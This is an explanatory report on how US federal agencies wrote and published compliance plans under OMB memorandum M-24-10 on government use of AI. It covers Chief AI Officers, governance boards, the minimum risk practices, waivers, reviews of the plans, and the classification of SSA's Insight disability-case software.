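# US federal agencies' compliance plans for OMB memorandum M-24-10 (September 2024)

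## What the memorandum required, and by when

Memorandum M-24-10 set rules for how US federal agencies may use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work. Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives federal agencies binding management instructions, issued it on March 28, 2024, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum required agencies to put a senior official in charge of AI, publish a list of their AI uses, and place safeguards around any use that could affect people's rights or safety. Each agency also had 180 days to publish a compliance plan explaining how it would meet these requirements. OMB replaced M-24-10 with another memorandum, M-25-21, on April 3, 2025.

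### Where the duty to publish a plan came from

Agencies' duty to submit compliance plans predates M-24-10 and comes from section 104 of the *AI in Government Act of 2020*, which became law that December. The section gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI, with a template for their plans. Each agency head then had 180 days from the memorandum to submit to OMB and post on the agency's website either a plan "to achieve consistency with the memorandum" or a written determination that the agency did not use AI and did not expect to.

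Agencies could not start on their plans until OMB issued its guidance. OMB missed its 270-day deadline, which fell in September 2021, two and a half years before M-24-10 appeared. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that agencies still could not write the plans because the plans had to be consistent with guidance that OMB had not issued. GAO repeated this finding in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

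By then OMB had a second deadline. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI (Federal Register, 2023, section 10.1), and OMB issued the memo on the last day. The order was also the source of many of the memo's stronger requirements. Congress had asked OMB to recommend approaches and identify best practices, but the order called for a Chief AI Officer at each agency, governance boards at the large ones, and "required minimum risk-management practices" for AI that affects rights or safety.

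OMB published a draft of the memo on November 1, 2023, and received 208 written submissions. It answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (OMB, 2024), issued the same day as the final memo. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB cited the 2020 Act, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, and its long-standing power over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted consequences for agencies that failed to comply, such as conditions on their budgets. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and would not commit to them in advance.

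Section 3(a)(iii) of M-24-10 implemented the statutory duty by requiring each agency to submit and post its plan, or its determination of no use, within 180 days and again every two years until 2036. The plan also had to cover updates to any existing AI principles at the agency. Some commenters thought that public plans would help attackers, but OMB answered that the Act requires publication. Others asked that each plan name the official responsible for each of its parts. OMB refused, saying that staff change and a fixed list would cause confusion. That reason is fair, but the refusal also allowed an agency to publish a complete plan without naming who was responsible for most of its promises.

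### Which agencies, and which AI

OMB addressed M-24-10 to nearly the whole executive branch. The memo's definition of "agency" covers departments, government corporations and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Biden's order had excluded the independent regulators from its definition. The memo's definition excludes the Federal Election Commission, GAO and contractor-run government laboratories.

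The memo made several exceptions for national security. It did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, a legal category for systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. Some commenters feared that an agency could exempt a policing or immigration tool by citing a trivial national security purpose. OMB replied that the executive order reserved national security systems for a separate memorandum, and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

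The Defense Department had to follow the memo for its other AI, but it did not have to list individual uses, and it reported totals instead. Intelligence agencies were exempt from both the public list and the minimum practices. OMB's table of deadlines lists no exemption from the compliance plan.

M-24-10 used a broad definition of AI that OMB took from a defense law. It covered machine learning models, however simple, and included systems overseen by a person. It did not cover software that only follows rules people wrote. OMB also excluded basic research and an agency's examination of a company's AI for regulatory or law enforcement purposes. The safeguards did not apply to state and local governments that run federally funded programs, although a few commenters had asked for that.

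### Rights, safety and "principal basis"

An agency had to list an ordinary use of AI, but the safeguards applied only to two categories, which could overlap. M-24-10 defines them as follows:

- Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, on their equal opportunities (in housing, credit or employment, for instance), or on their access to critical government resources or services.
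- Safety-impacting AI is AI that either triggers an action directly or supplies a principal basis for someone's decision, where that action or decision could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets or resources.

Whether a use of AI is rights-impacting depends largely on the term "principal basis", which OMB did not define. If a benefits office uses a model to score veterans' applications and denies every application below a cut-off, the score is a principal basis for the denial, and the model is rights-impacting. Software that sorts incoming medical and pay records into separate folders does not provide a principal basis for the decision if a claims officer then reads the whole file and decides.

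Many tools fall between those two, such as a program that summarizes each application for a busy officer. OMB contrasted summarizing news articles with reviewing applications for veterans' benefits, but only to show that the right tests depend on the setting. It did not explain how far an officer must look beyond the summary before the summary stops being a principal basis for the decision.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, later interpreted "principal basis" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, though only for hiring and under M-25-21. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, OPM does not think human review alone is enough to keep an AI's output from being a principal basis. The output generally stops being one when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic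 of the decision and adopts the result. Agencies writing their plans in 2024 had no such interpretation to work from.

An appendix to M-24-10 lists 14 groups of purposes that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting, including controlling electrical grids and moving vehicles autonomously, and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. The lists cover AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. This is a looser test than the memorandum's definitions, which require the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision or action. If a listed tool didn't meet the definitions, the Chief AI Officer could exempt it with a documented risk assessment.

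### The Chief AI Officer and the governance board

Each agency had 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer and notify OMB of its choice. At the 24 large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies), the officer had to hold a Senior Executive Service post or equivalent. At other agencies, the minimum rank was GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary civil service pay scale. An agency could give the job to its chief information officer or chief data officer if that person had significant expertise in AI. Some commenters wanted these dual appointments to be temporary, but OMB set no time limit, citing differences in agencies' size, mission and budget.

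M-24-10 gave the chief AI officer 21 duties. Some involved coordination, such as advising the head of the agency, writing the compliance plan, keeping the list of AI uses, and working out costs with the chief financial officer. Others involved promoting AI, including removing barriers to its use and advocating its benefits inside the agency and to the public. For the rest, which concerned risk, the officer had to run the risk program, oversee compliance, and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. The same person therefore had to both promote AI and police its use, which is an uncomfortable combination. The officer could not delegate decisions to exempt a listed use or waive a safeguard.

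CFO Act agencies also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary, or the equivalent official, had to chair it, with the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair, and OMB told agencies not to assign either role to anyone else. The full board had to meet at least twice a year. Its members had to include senior officials responsible for:

- information technology, cybersecurity, data, statistics and privacy
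- civil rights and civil liberties, equity, and customer experience
- personnel, procurement, budget, legal affairs and agency management
- program evaluation, and the use of AI within the agency's program offices

OMB suggested adding the inspector general's office and consulting outside experts, but required neither. An agency could use an existing body if it met the memo's requirements for a board. Four departments (Defense, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, and State) already had boards when the memo came out, according to the White House's *Administration announces completion of 150-day actions*. Smaller agencies did not need a board, but they still had to coordinate their officials.

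### The minimum practices

By December 1, 2024 an agency had to meet the minimum practices for each rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, or else stop using the AI. (It could ask OMB for up to a year more, or its Chief AI Officer could waive a practice in writing.) For both categories, M-24-10 required agencies to:

- write an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data
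- test the AI in conditions as close as possible to those of its real use
- have an office that did not help develop the system evaluate it independently
- monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights and safety
- review the risks at least once a year, and after any significant modification, with fresh testing
- mitigate new risks, and stop using the AI if they stay above an acceptable level
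- train the people who operate it, including against the habit of trusting the machine too readily
- identify decisions that the AI may not make without additional human oversight
- give public notice, with a plain-language description in the agency's list of AI uses

For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to:

- check whether the AI performs worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate the disparities that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias
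- consult affected communities and the public
- keep monitoring for discrimination once the AI is in use
- notify people when the AI leads to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits
- offer human consideration and a possible remedy to anyone who contests the result
- let people opt out in favor of a human alternative

As an example of the opt-out, the White House said an airline passenger could decline facial recognition at the security checkpoint without being delayed or losing their place in line.

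Several of these duties left agencies discretion, so two agencies could both comply and still offer the public rather different protection. Agencies had to offer an appeal and an opt-out only "where practicable", and they did not have to offer an opt-out where the AI was used solely to investigate fraud, cybersecurity incidents or crimes. An agency that could not get a vendor's data could rely on a sufficient description of it. OMB also explained that an agency that received negative feedback from public consultation did not have to drop a system unless the agency itself concluded that the system would do more harm than good.

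### The calendar

The plan was one of several deadlines that year.

| Date in 2024 | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| March 28 | OMB issues M-24-10 and the clock starts |
| May 27 | Designate a Chief AI Officer; at CFO Act agencies, also convene a governance board (60 days) |
| September 24 | Publish a compliance plan or a written determination of no use (180 days) |
| October 15 | Send OMB any requests for extra time on the minimum practices |
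| December 1 | Meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI; publish summaries of exemptions and waivers |
| December 16 | Submit the list of AI uses to OMB, then post the public version |

M-24-10 gives the deadline for compliance plans only as 180 days. Counting from the memorandum's issue on March 28, 2024, the plans were due by September 24, 2024.

Extension requests were due "prior to" October 15 under the memo, but "by" that day under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), issued on August 14. That guidance also set the December 16 date, since the memo had required only that agencies update their lists every year.

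OMB first proposed an August 1 deadline for the minimum practices, but moved it to December 1 after many commenters called the earlier date too aggressive. As a result, the compliance plans were due a little under ten weeks before the safeguards they were meant to explain, instead of nearly eight weeks after. An agency could therefore publish a proper plan in September with much of the work still to do, and readers might have to wait until after December 1 to see the agency's 2024 list of the AI it was using.

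## Publishing the plan, naming the officials and listing the AI uses

In M-24-10, Young promised agencies templates for their compliance plans, and OMB supplied questions under three headings, on governance, innovation and risk. At the Department of Agriculture (USDA), *USDA Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (Alvares, 2024) reproduces the questions in full above the department's answers. Most other agencies kept the headings but not the exact questions.

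### The template and the Stanford study

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the template from wording that recurred across the plans. Their white paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, is the most detailed review of the plans as a group. It was a joint project of Stanford University and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The researchers listed 266 agencies and subagencies, then searched official websites and the wider web for each one's compliance plan and Chief AI Officer. They also read agencies' budget requests and interviewed Chief AI Officers, who spoke anonymously. Their data run to October 20, 2024.

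The reconstructed template has 18 items:

- Six concern governance: updating internal AI policies, the offices on the governance body, what that body should achieve, its use of outside experts, how the agency collects its AI uses, and how it handles uses that it need not list individually.
- Seven concern innovation: barriers to using AI, generative AI, hiring, training, sharing code, encouraging others to share code and data, and spreading good practice.
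- Five concern risk: how the agency identifies rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, any criteria of its own for waivers, how it handles waivers, how it blocks or shuts down AI that breaks the rules, and who answers for the minimum practices.

Wang and colleagues turned these items into 58 narrower questions, which they call indicators. The item on the governance body's offices, for example, became "Is there an AI governance body?" and "Does the agency identify the offices?" They marked each plan "yes", "partial" or "no" on each indicator.

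A "yes" means only that the agency addressed the point. The measure may not work, or even exist yet, since some indicators cover only intentions. An agency could receive a "no" without breaching M-24-10, which did not require answers to every question in the template. More indicators cover innovation (26 of the 58, including seven on hiring alone) than risk (16), so an agency could look responsive overall while writing little about safeguards.

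### Who published

By October 20, 2024, Wang and colleagues had found 42 compliance plans and 13 written determinations of no AI use. All 24 CFO Act agencies had published a plan, 19 of them by the September 24 deadline. The other five (the Departments of Justice, Education and Commerce, the Small Business Administration and the Social Security Administration) followed within several weeks.

Large agencies outside the CFO Act did worse. Of the 11 with at least 1,000 employees, six published a plan or a determination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the National Labor Relations Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission published on time. The Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the US Agency for Global Media were late. The total may be seven, because Wang and colleagues list the National Archives as having published nothing but cite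 its plan elsewhere.

The 55 documents amount to 21 percent of the 266 agencies and subagencies, and 64 percent of the 86 agencies that are not part of a larger one. Among the 35 largest agencies, the rate is 86 percent. The 64 percent figure is probably the fairest for the government as a whole, because OMB had not specified whether a bureau needed a plan separate from its department's, and 173 bureaus and smaller agencies relied on a parent organization. This avoided duplicate work, but a plan written for all of Homeland Security could easily omit a problem specific to one of its agencies.

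Wang and colleagues compare the 86 percent with the response to a 2019 executive order that also required agencies to publish AI plans. Only five of 40 did. The improvement is large, but the comparison is loose because the earlier plans concerned how agencies regulate other people's AI, and the 40 agencies were a different group from the 35.

Two other counts were lower. The government technology news site FedScoop found 22 plans the day after the deadline, according to its article *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo*. This first search was hard because OMB had set a standard web address for agencies' lists of AI uses but not for their plans. Justice, Education and the Social Security Administration told FedScoop that their plans would appear soon, and the Small Business Administration said the same a day later. OMB would not say how many agencies had met the deadline.

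The second count came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) reported on November 21 that 31 of 50 agencies had posted plans, and concluded that only about half had complied by the deadline. Her list includes 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies. It omits the Small Business Administration, whose *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) was online by early October. It also includes four agencies that Wang and colleagues recorded as late, so it cannot show how many agencies met the deadline. She counted plans that were "readily found", left out determinations of no use, and did not explain how she chose the 50 agencies.

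The three counts are compatible because FedScoop's covers what a reporter could find within a day or two, Tobin-Miyaji's covers an unexplained sample, and Stanford's comes from a systematic search nearly four weeks after the deadline.

### What the plans contained

The table gives the number of plans, out of 42, in which Wang and colleagues found each element.

| Element | Plans |
|---|---|
| An internal AI governance body | 37 |
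| The offices represented on it | 33 |
| How the body would achieve its aims | 14 |
| An intention to consult outside experts | 26 |
| A process for collecting AI uses | 31 |
| How the list would cover every use | 23 |
| How the agency would track changes to listed uses | 21 |
| A procedure for uses excluded from individual listing | 15 |
| Barriers to responsible use of AI | 28 |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 |
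| Safeguards for generative AI | 14 |
| An explanation of how those safeguards work | 9 |
| Training for existing staff | 37 |
| The hiring powers the agency would use | 17 |

Agencies more often reported having a measure in place than explained how it worked. Most had a governance body, but only a third explained how it would achieve its aims. Similarly, 25 agencies had guidance on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but only nine explained their safeguards.

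The count of governance bodies may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues write that all 24 CFO Act agencies mentioned one, but they also list the Labor Department and NASA among the five agencies whose plans did not identify theirs. The 37 also include agencies that convened a board without being required to. For instance, the Federal Reserve Board described two governing bodies under its Chief AI Officer in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024).

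The low figure for excluded uses is harder to interpret because some agencies had nothing to exclude. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said in its answer that it had no uses to exclude.

Agencies that explained their generative AI safeguards chose very different ones. The Social Security Administration blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services because it feared they would disclose personal data. The State Department let staff use the technology but required a person to review every output, regardless of the audience.

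On barriers, agencies complained about much the same things. Wang and colleagues group the complaints into five:

- **Money.** The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement.
- **Expertise.** USDA wrote that, like most agencies, it lacked enough staff who understood AI.
- **Computing.** Energy Department staff could not use advanced AI tools from the leading cloud companies because many were still waiting for the government's security authorization, according to MeriTalk's *NIST details help to agencies in publishing AI compliance plans*.
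- **Data.** Several agencies had trouble obtaining data for AI models, checking its quality or protecting it.
- **Unclear rules.** The Treasury Department complained that federal guidance on what counts as AI kept changing.

The last complaint matters most for the lists of AI uses, because an agency that isn't sure what counts as AI can't be sure its list is complete.

Alvares acknowledged that software companies were adding generative AI to products USDA already used, and that the department lacked the resources to review the terms of service, test the software's limits or even find out which model a product ran on. USDA could hardly assess the risks of these additions until it had a review process, which it planned to develop in the 2025 fiscal year.

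Most agencies planned to train their current staff, while only five were setting up teams devoted to AI and seven were expanding existing ones.

### Four plans compared

Four agencies' chapters on governance and inventories show the range behind these totals.

GSA ranked first for responsiveness in the Stanford study. Under GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), a board of senior officials decides on every rights-impacting or safety-impacting use, and a separate AI Safety Team reviews all proposed uses. The Chief AI Officer assigns each proposal to a team member, who must summarize it in their own words and present it to the others. Every office must answer an annual request for its current and planned AI, however small the system. GSA also planned to look for AI in its security approvals and software requests, which could catch uses that offices failed to report.

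USDA's governance body, the AI Council, has 19 voting members, including the heads of its main program areas. The general counsel and a privacy officer may attend but not vote, although M-24-10 required boards to represent both legal affairs and privacy. To compile the inventory, the Chief AI Officer sends a request twice a year to the data officers in each program area, who contact the people working on AI and check their answers. Anyone who wants to keep a use off the public list must justify the omission on one of three grounds: the security of national facilities, research not intended for the department's operations, or projects that never reached development. If USDA later adopts a research project for its operations, the project goes on the main list.

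The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had less in place. Its governance board had met once, in May 2024, and planned to meet again in late fall. Each division had to name a senior liaison for AI, a sensible step in a department that size. But most of the inventory chapter in HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) concerns procedures that the department intended to write "as necessary", as does the material on excluded uses. HHS listed five barriers in a few words each, such as "Data management", whereas USDA gave each of its five at least a paragraph.

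The EEOC, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, is a much smaller agency and had no duty to convene a board. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Ghorakavi, 2024) described a new group drawn from the offices of information technology, the chair and the general counsel. The group was going through all the agency's software to find AI, which is practical at that scale and doesn't depend on staff volunteering information. The EEOC also added an AI questionnaire to its purchasing process. However, the agency committed to updating its inventory and evaluation process at least every two years, while M-24-10 required a new inventory every year.

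The scores largely don't reflect these differences. Wang and colleagues name NASA as the only CFO Act agency that did not identify all the offices on its governance body, so USDA and HHS must both have passed that test. USDA listed all 19 positions, while HHS named only the Deputy Secretary and the acting Chief AI Officer and described everyone else as "representative senior leadership" from its divisions.

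### Who became Chief AI Officer

According to an OMB spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024), all 24 CFO Act agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named a Chief AI Officer by the May 2024 deadline. OMB later released a roster of officers at those 24 agencies and 31 others, according to MeriTalk's *Meet the expanded roster of Federal agency CAIOs*. Wang and colleagues found 80 officers, partly because they also counted those at bureaus inside departments, such as the FBI. They suspect the real number is higher, since some agencies may have told OMB but not the public.

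Of those 80 officers, 71 also held another post. At least 23 were chief information officers, 12 chief data officers and five chief technology officers. A few held three titles at once. Alvares was also USDA's chief data officer, and Ghorakavi was also the EEOC's deputy chief information officer. HHS had an acting officer and was recruiting a permanent one.

Chief AI Officers gave Wang and colleagues several reasons for their dual role. Agencies had 60 days to fill the post and no new money for it. An insider already knew the agency's systems and data, and colleagues might have resisted adding another senior executive. A small agency might not have enough AI work for a full-time officer.

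Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post because they had to oversee AI projects and answer questions from Congress, auditors and the press, and a second job left less time for this work. M-24-10 supports their view by requiring AI to be "a primary role" of the officer at CFO Act agencies, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general". It is hard to see how someone who also runs a large department's entire IT operation meets that standard. Such an officer may also have to decide on waivers for software that their own office bought. The double role is reasonable at an agency the size of the EEOC, but much harder to defend at a cabinet department.

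OMB allowed double appointments only for officials with significant expertise in AI. Wang and colleagues found that 45 of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had held jobs focused on AI. Three had doctorates in computer science. One officer told them that the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI. Only the Justice Department hired from outside government, appointing Jonathan Mayer, a professor of computer science and public affairs. The researchers relied on public biographies, which are a rough guide to expertise, and did not count certificates or informal training.

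Few of these officers had their own budget. In requests for the 2025 fiscal year, 18 agencies asked for money specifically for the Chief AI Officer and 20 asked for staff to support the role. Outside the Defense Department, the staff requests ranged from one to nine full-time positions, and the average request for running the office was $270,000. Defense asked for $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Office, which it set up in 2022 and which does far more than comply with M-24-10.

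These figures are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. The Transportation Department's request is dated March 8, 2024, nearly three weeks before OMB issued the memorandum. Agencies had known since the previous fall that they would each need a Chief AI Officer, but they did not yet have the final list of duties to budget for. Some may also have paid for the work out of general technology budgets, which the researchers could not see.

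### "Compliance theater"

Wang and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the early effort risked creating "a culture of compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules formally but neglect the leadership the rules were meant to produce. They blame short reporting deadlines and a narrow focus on risk requirements, which crowded out the rest of the Chief AI Officer's job, including promoting AI.

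The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The white paper cites six interviews, four of them held before the plans were due, when officers were probably feeling the deadlines most. It also cautions that the interviewees may not represent all Chief AI Officers. Its scores can't show whether the warning is right, because an agency with working controls could receive the same marks as one with well-written promises.

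Actions an agency had already taken are a better guide. USDA set up a review board for generative AI in October 2023, with members from its civil rights, security and legal offices. By the time of the plan, the board had considered more than 20 proposals and allowed 12 to proceed to an exploration phase. It was at least making decisions about particular uses of AI, though Alvares did not say how many of the other proposals it had rejected and how many were still waiting.

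## Deciding which AI uses need safeguards, and when they can be waived

After identifying their AI uses, agencies had to decide which ones needed the minimum practices. M-24-10 required them to check every current and planned use against the definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. It exempted two activities from the practices: evaluating a product solely to decide whether to buy it, and running an AI system under controlled conditions to carry out the tests the memo requires.

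The next step was to check the appendix of presumed uses. The agency had to report any listed use in its inventory as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, unless the Chief AI Officer exempted it. An unlisted use could still meet either definition, because the lists were not exhaustive.

The appendix mattered because it forced agencies to give reasons for exempting a listed use. The Chief AI Officer needed a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its setting. But if an agency thought an unlisted use fell outside the definitions, or staff decided that a tool did not "significantly influence" a listed decision and so did not belong on the list, the agency only had to answer "neither" on OMB's August 2024 inventory form. The easiest way to avoid the safeguards was therefore to conclude at the outset that the presumption did not apply, and the public would never see the reasoning.

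### Exemptions, waivers and extensions

If a use fell into either category, the agency had to apply the minimum practices, get a waiver or an extension, or stop using the AI. The table compares waivers and extensions with the exemption for listed uses.

| | Exemption determination | Waiver | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The agency's Chief AI Officer | OMB |
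| Test | The listed use does not meet the definitions | Following the practice would increase overall risks to rights or safety, or unacceptably impede critical operations | The use cannot feasibly meet the practices by December 1, 2024 |
| Time limit | None, but the agency must certify it every year | None, but the agency must certify it every year | Up to one year, with no renewal |
| What the agency must publish | A summary with the justification | A summary with the justification | No summary, but the inventory form asks whether the agency requested one |

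An exemption freed an AI use from all the minimum practices, while a waiver lifted only specified practices. A Chief AI Officer could cover several closely related systems with one exemption or waiver if their risks were substantially identical. The officer had to reassess each decision after any significant change in how the agency used the AI. M-24-10 also allowed a waiver of the duty to let people opt out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.

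An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice indefinitely without OMB's approval, though the agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Only OMB could grant an extension, and an agency that needed one had to justify the delay, explain how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for meeting every practice. This is odd, because waivers could last longer than extensions but faced less outside scrutiny.

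M-24-10's test for waivers left agencies a lot of room because the memo does not define "unacceptable impediment" or "critical agency operations". There is a reasonable case for leaving waivers to the agencies, which know their systems far better than OMB does. The main check was public disclosure, which was required only as far as other laws and policies allowed.

Even after completing the paperwork, an agency had to stop using an AI system if the system's benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or if the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. For systems already in use in March 2024, Young let agencies work out how to shut them down without significantly disrupting essential government functions. She told agencies to enforce the rules through existing procedures where possible, such as the Authorization to Operate, the security approval for a federal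 computer system.

### Risk management in the plans

The plans' risk chapters were supposed to explain how each agency would decide which AI uses need safeguards and when to waive them. GSA's AI Safety Team recommends how to classify a use based on its data, intended outcomes and potential for bias or harm. GSA had not added any criteria to those in the memo.

OPM's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) assigns the first assessment to three people, one each from the offices responsible for legal affairs, privacy, and diversity and accessibility. An office that proposes an AI project fills in a form about its purpose, risks, users and data. The reviewers recommend a classification to the Chief AI Officer and revisit it at each later stage of development. None of them comes from the technology office, which is a strength, but the acting Chief AI Officer who received their recommendation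 was also the chief information officer. OPM had written extra criteria for uses specific to its mission but did not include them in the plan.

The State Department classified its AI uses during the annual inventory, according to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024). It was still writing guidance on how staff should get approval for a rights-impacting or safety-impacting use. Until that guidance took effect, a project that started just after one inventory might have waited most of a year to be classified.

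The three agencies later reported very different results. According to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), OPM put both of its uses in the protected categories, GSA one of 24, and State none of 51. Agencies use AI for different purposes, so these figures can't show which of them classified correctly. State's zero is still surprising because the memo's list of presumed uses includes several kinds of biometric identification. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* noted that State's plan did not specifically address the department's biometric activities. Some of those activities may have qualified for an exclusion, such as the one for national security systems.

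None of the three agencies had its own criteria for granting waivers, which was allowed because OMB's template covered such criteria only if an agency had developed them. OPM promised that before granting a waiver, it would write criteria for limiting the risks. GSA went further than the memo by requiring its governance board, as well as its Chief AI Officer, to approve waivers. GSA had issued no waivers by September 2024, and OPM had not found a use that would need one.

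The State Department planned to track waivers through its annual inventory and report the details at that time. Annual reporting would be too slow to meet the 30-day rule, but the department also wrote that it was following OMB's August guidance, which repeats the rule.

On blocking and monitoring AI, the agencies mixed working controls with plans for future ones:

| Agency | Described as in place in September 2024 | Still to come |
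|---|---|---|
| GSA | Board review before deployment; network monitoring with automated alerts | More capacity to monitor how AI behaves and performs; periodic audits of the minimum practices |
| OPM | Approval at each stage of development; a dashboard that looks for AI in the agency's cloud systems | Agency-wide monitoring; full integration of AI controls into security approvals |
| State | Central approval of AI products; a team for independent testing | Guidance on managing risks; a duty to get the Chief Data and AI Officer's approval for each protected use |

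The left-hand column is based on the agencies' own descriptions, and some of the controls in it are less useful than they sound. For example, network monitoring can show that staff are using an unapproved AI service, but not whether an approved one treats applicants fairly.

The Defense Department wrote that many of its existing activities met the memo's requirements, but its Chief Digital and AI Officer had yet to develop department-wide guidance on the minimum practices and on requesting waivers, according to Biometric Update. The Department of Veterans Affairs was updating its security, privacy and technology approvals to route AI projects into its inventory and governance process.

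GSA had the most detailed procedure for shutting down AI. The board and the chief information officer's office would issue a termination order, staff would revoke access and secure or destroy the data, and an incident team would review what went wrong. OPM would stop the system immediately and suspend its Authorization to Operate, a control the agency already enforced. At State, the person responsible for a use had to shut it down at the Chief Data and AI Officer's direction, and could restart it only with a supervised plan for compliance. State also relied on that person to certify compliance every year, which is a weak check unless someone else examines the evidence. The department promised independent reviews only after a significant change.

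### The Electronic Privacy Information Center's review

While OMB was drafting the memo, the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged it to adopt strong safeguards. Tobin-Miyaji's November 2024 review for the group covered 31 plans. The one thing she praised was many agencies' adoption of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She argued that a shared framework would make agencies' risk assessments more consistent and help them learn from each other. She may be right, but M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to use the framework, and mentioning it in a plan takes little effort.

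Tobin-Miyaji's main complaint was that the plans were vague. The Energy Department had assigned a working group to facilitate the minimum practices, and wrote that it would evaluate the uses in its inventory to see which met the criteria. She objected that this only repeated the memo, without explaining how the department would evaluate a use or what would happen if one failed. In the section of the template for barriers to responsible AI that agencies had identified, the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote that it planned to set up a working group to identify them. Both examples support her, but the complaint is much less fair to GSA and OPM, which explained who reviews a use, at what stage, and how they would shut it down.

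She also criticized agencies for writing almost nothing about their AI uses, and often not even linking to their existing inventories. M-24-10 did not require the plans to list uses, and the template's questions were about procedures. Agencies had until December 16 to submit their 2024 inventories, the first in which they had to identify rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, so some of the information she found missing was not due for another twelve weeks. Still, agencies could easily have added a link, and one worked example would have shown readers how an agency interpreted "principal basis".

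The older inventories were also of little help. Tobin-Miyaji cited the Treasury Department's entry for a chatbot, which described the language model but not who would use the chatbot. Her group had asked OMB to require agencies to report each system's limitations, data inputs, test results and incident reports. OMB's 2024 form met part of this request, with questions about an AI's purpose, outputs, training data and main risks. On testing, however, agencies only had to select an answer about whether they had tested the AI in real-world conditions.

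She also complained that agencies relied on other documents. To understand the Department of Homeland Security's 13-page plan, a reader would need another 41 pages of policies, and GSA's plan referred to a 31-page directive and internal guidance on generative AI. The extra reading is a minor problem if the documents are public, since a binding directive may tell the reader more than a summary of it. Unpublished guidance is a more serious problem because nobody outside the agency can check it.

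Finally, Tobin-Miyaji thought agencies were hiring people to build AI but neglecting to hire people to oversee it. She cited the Transportation Department and NASA, whose sections on talent covered technical skills but not governance or risk assessment. OMB may be partly responsible, because its template put hiring under innovation instead of risk. OPM did include AI ethics among the skills it was looking for, though.

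### Insight and Behavidence

Two of Tobin-Miyaji's examples show how hard it can be to classify a use. The first is Insight, software that judges and appeals staff at the Social Security Administration use for disability cases. In an inventory that predates M-24-10, the Social Security Administration (2024) said the software analyzes the text of a decision and other case data, then alerts the user to possible quality problems. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), by a task force of disability and technology experts, explains that Insight looks for weaknesses and inconsistencies in judges' draft opinions.

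Disability benefits clearly fall within the definition of rights-impacting AI, but it is harder to determine whether Insight's output is a principal basis for granting or denying them. The agency told Senator Ron Wyden that the output is a starting point for the user's analysis, and that the user remains responsible for its accuracy. For example, if a judge learns from an alert that a draft lacks a required finding, adds the finding, and reaches the same result, Insight has improved the decision without being a principal basis for it.

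Tobin-Miyaji considered Insight rights-impacting because it affects access to benefits, but that reasoning leaves out the "principal basis" test. She had better evidence in a 2019 report by the agency's inspector general, which found that appeals analysts used Insight to analyze judges' decisions and recommend whether to affirm, modify, reverse or send them back. In that role, the tool is much closer to the outcome. A fifth of the staff who answered the inspector general's survey also reported problems with the accuracy of Insight's flags, and it was unclear whether the agency had since fixed those problems.

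The list of presumed uses is easier to apply. It includes AI that would control or significantly influence decisions about eligibility for critical government benefits. Insight helps staff decide which rulings to overturn, so it probably has significant influence. If so, the agency had to treat it as rights-impacting unless the Chief AI Officer exempted it, and the argument that a person always makes the final decision belonged in a published justification.

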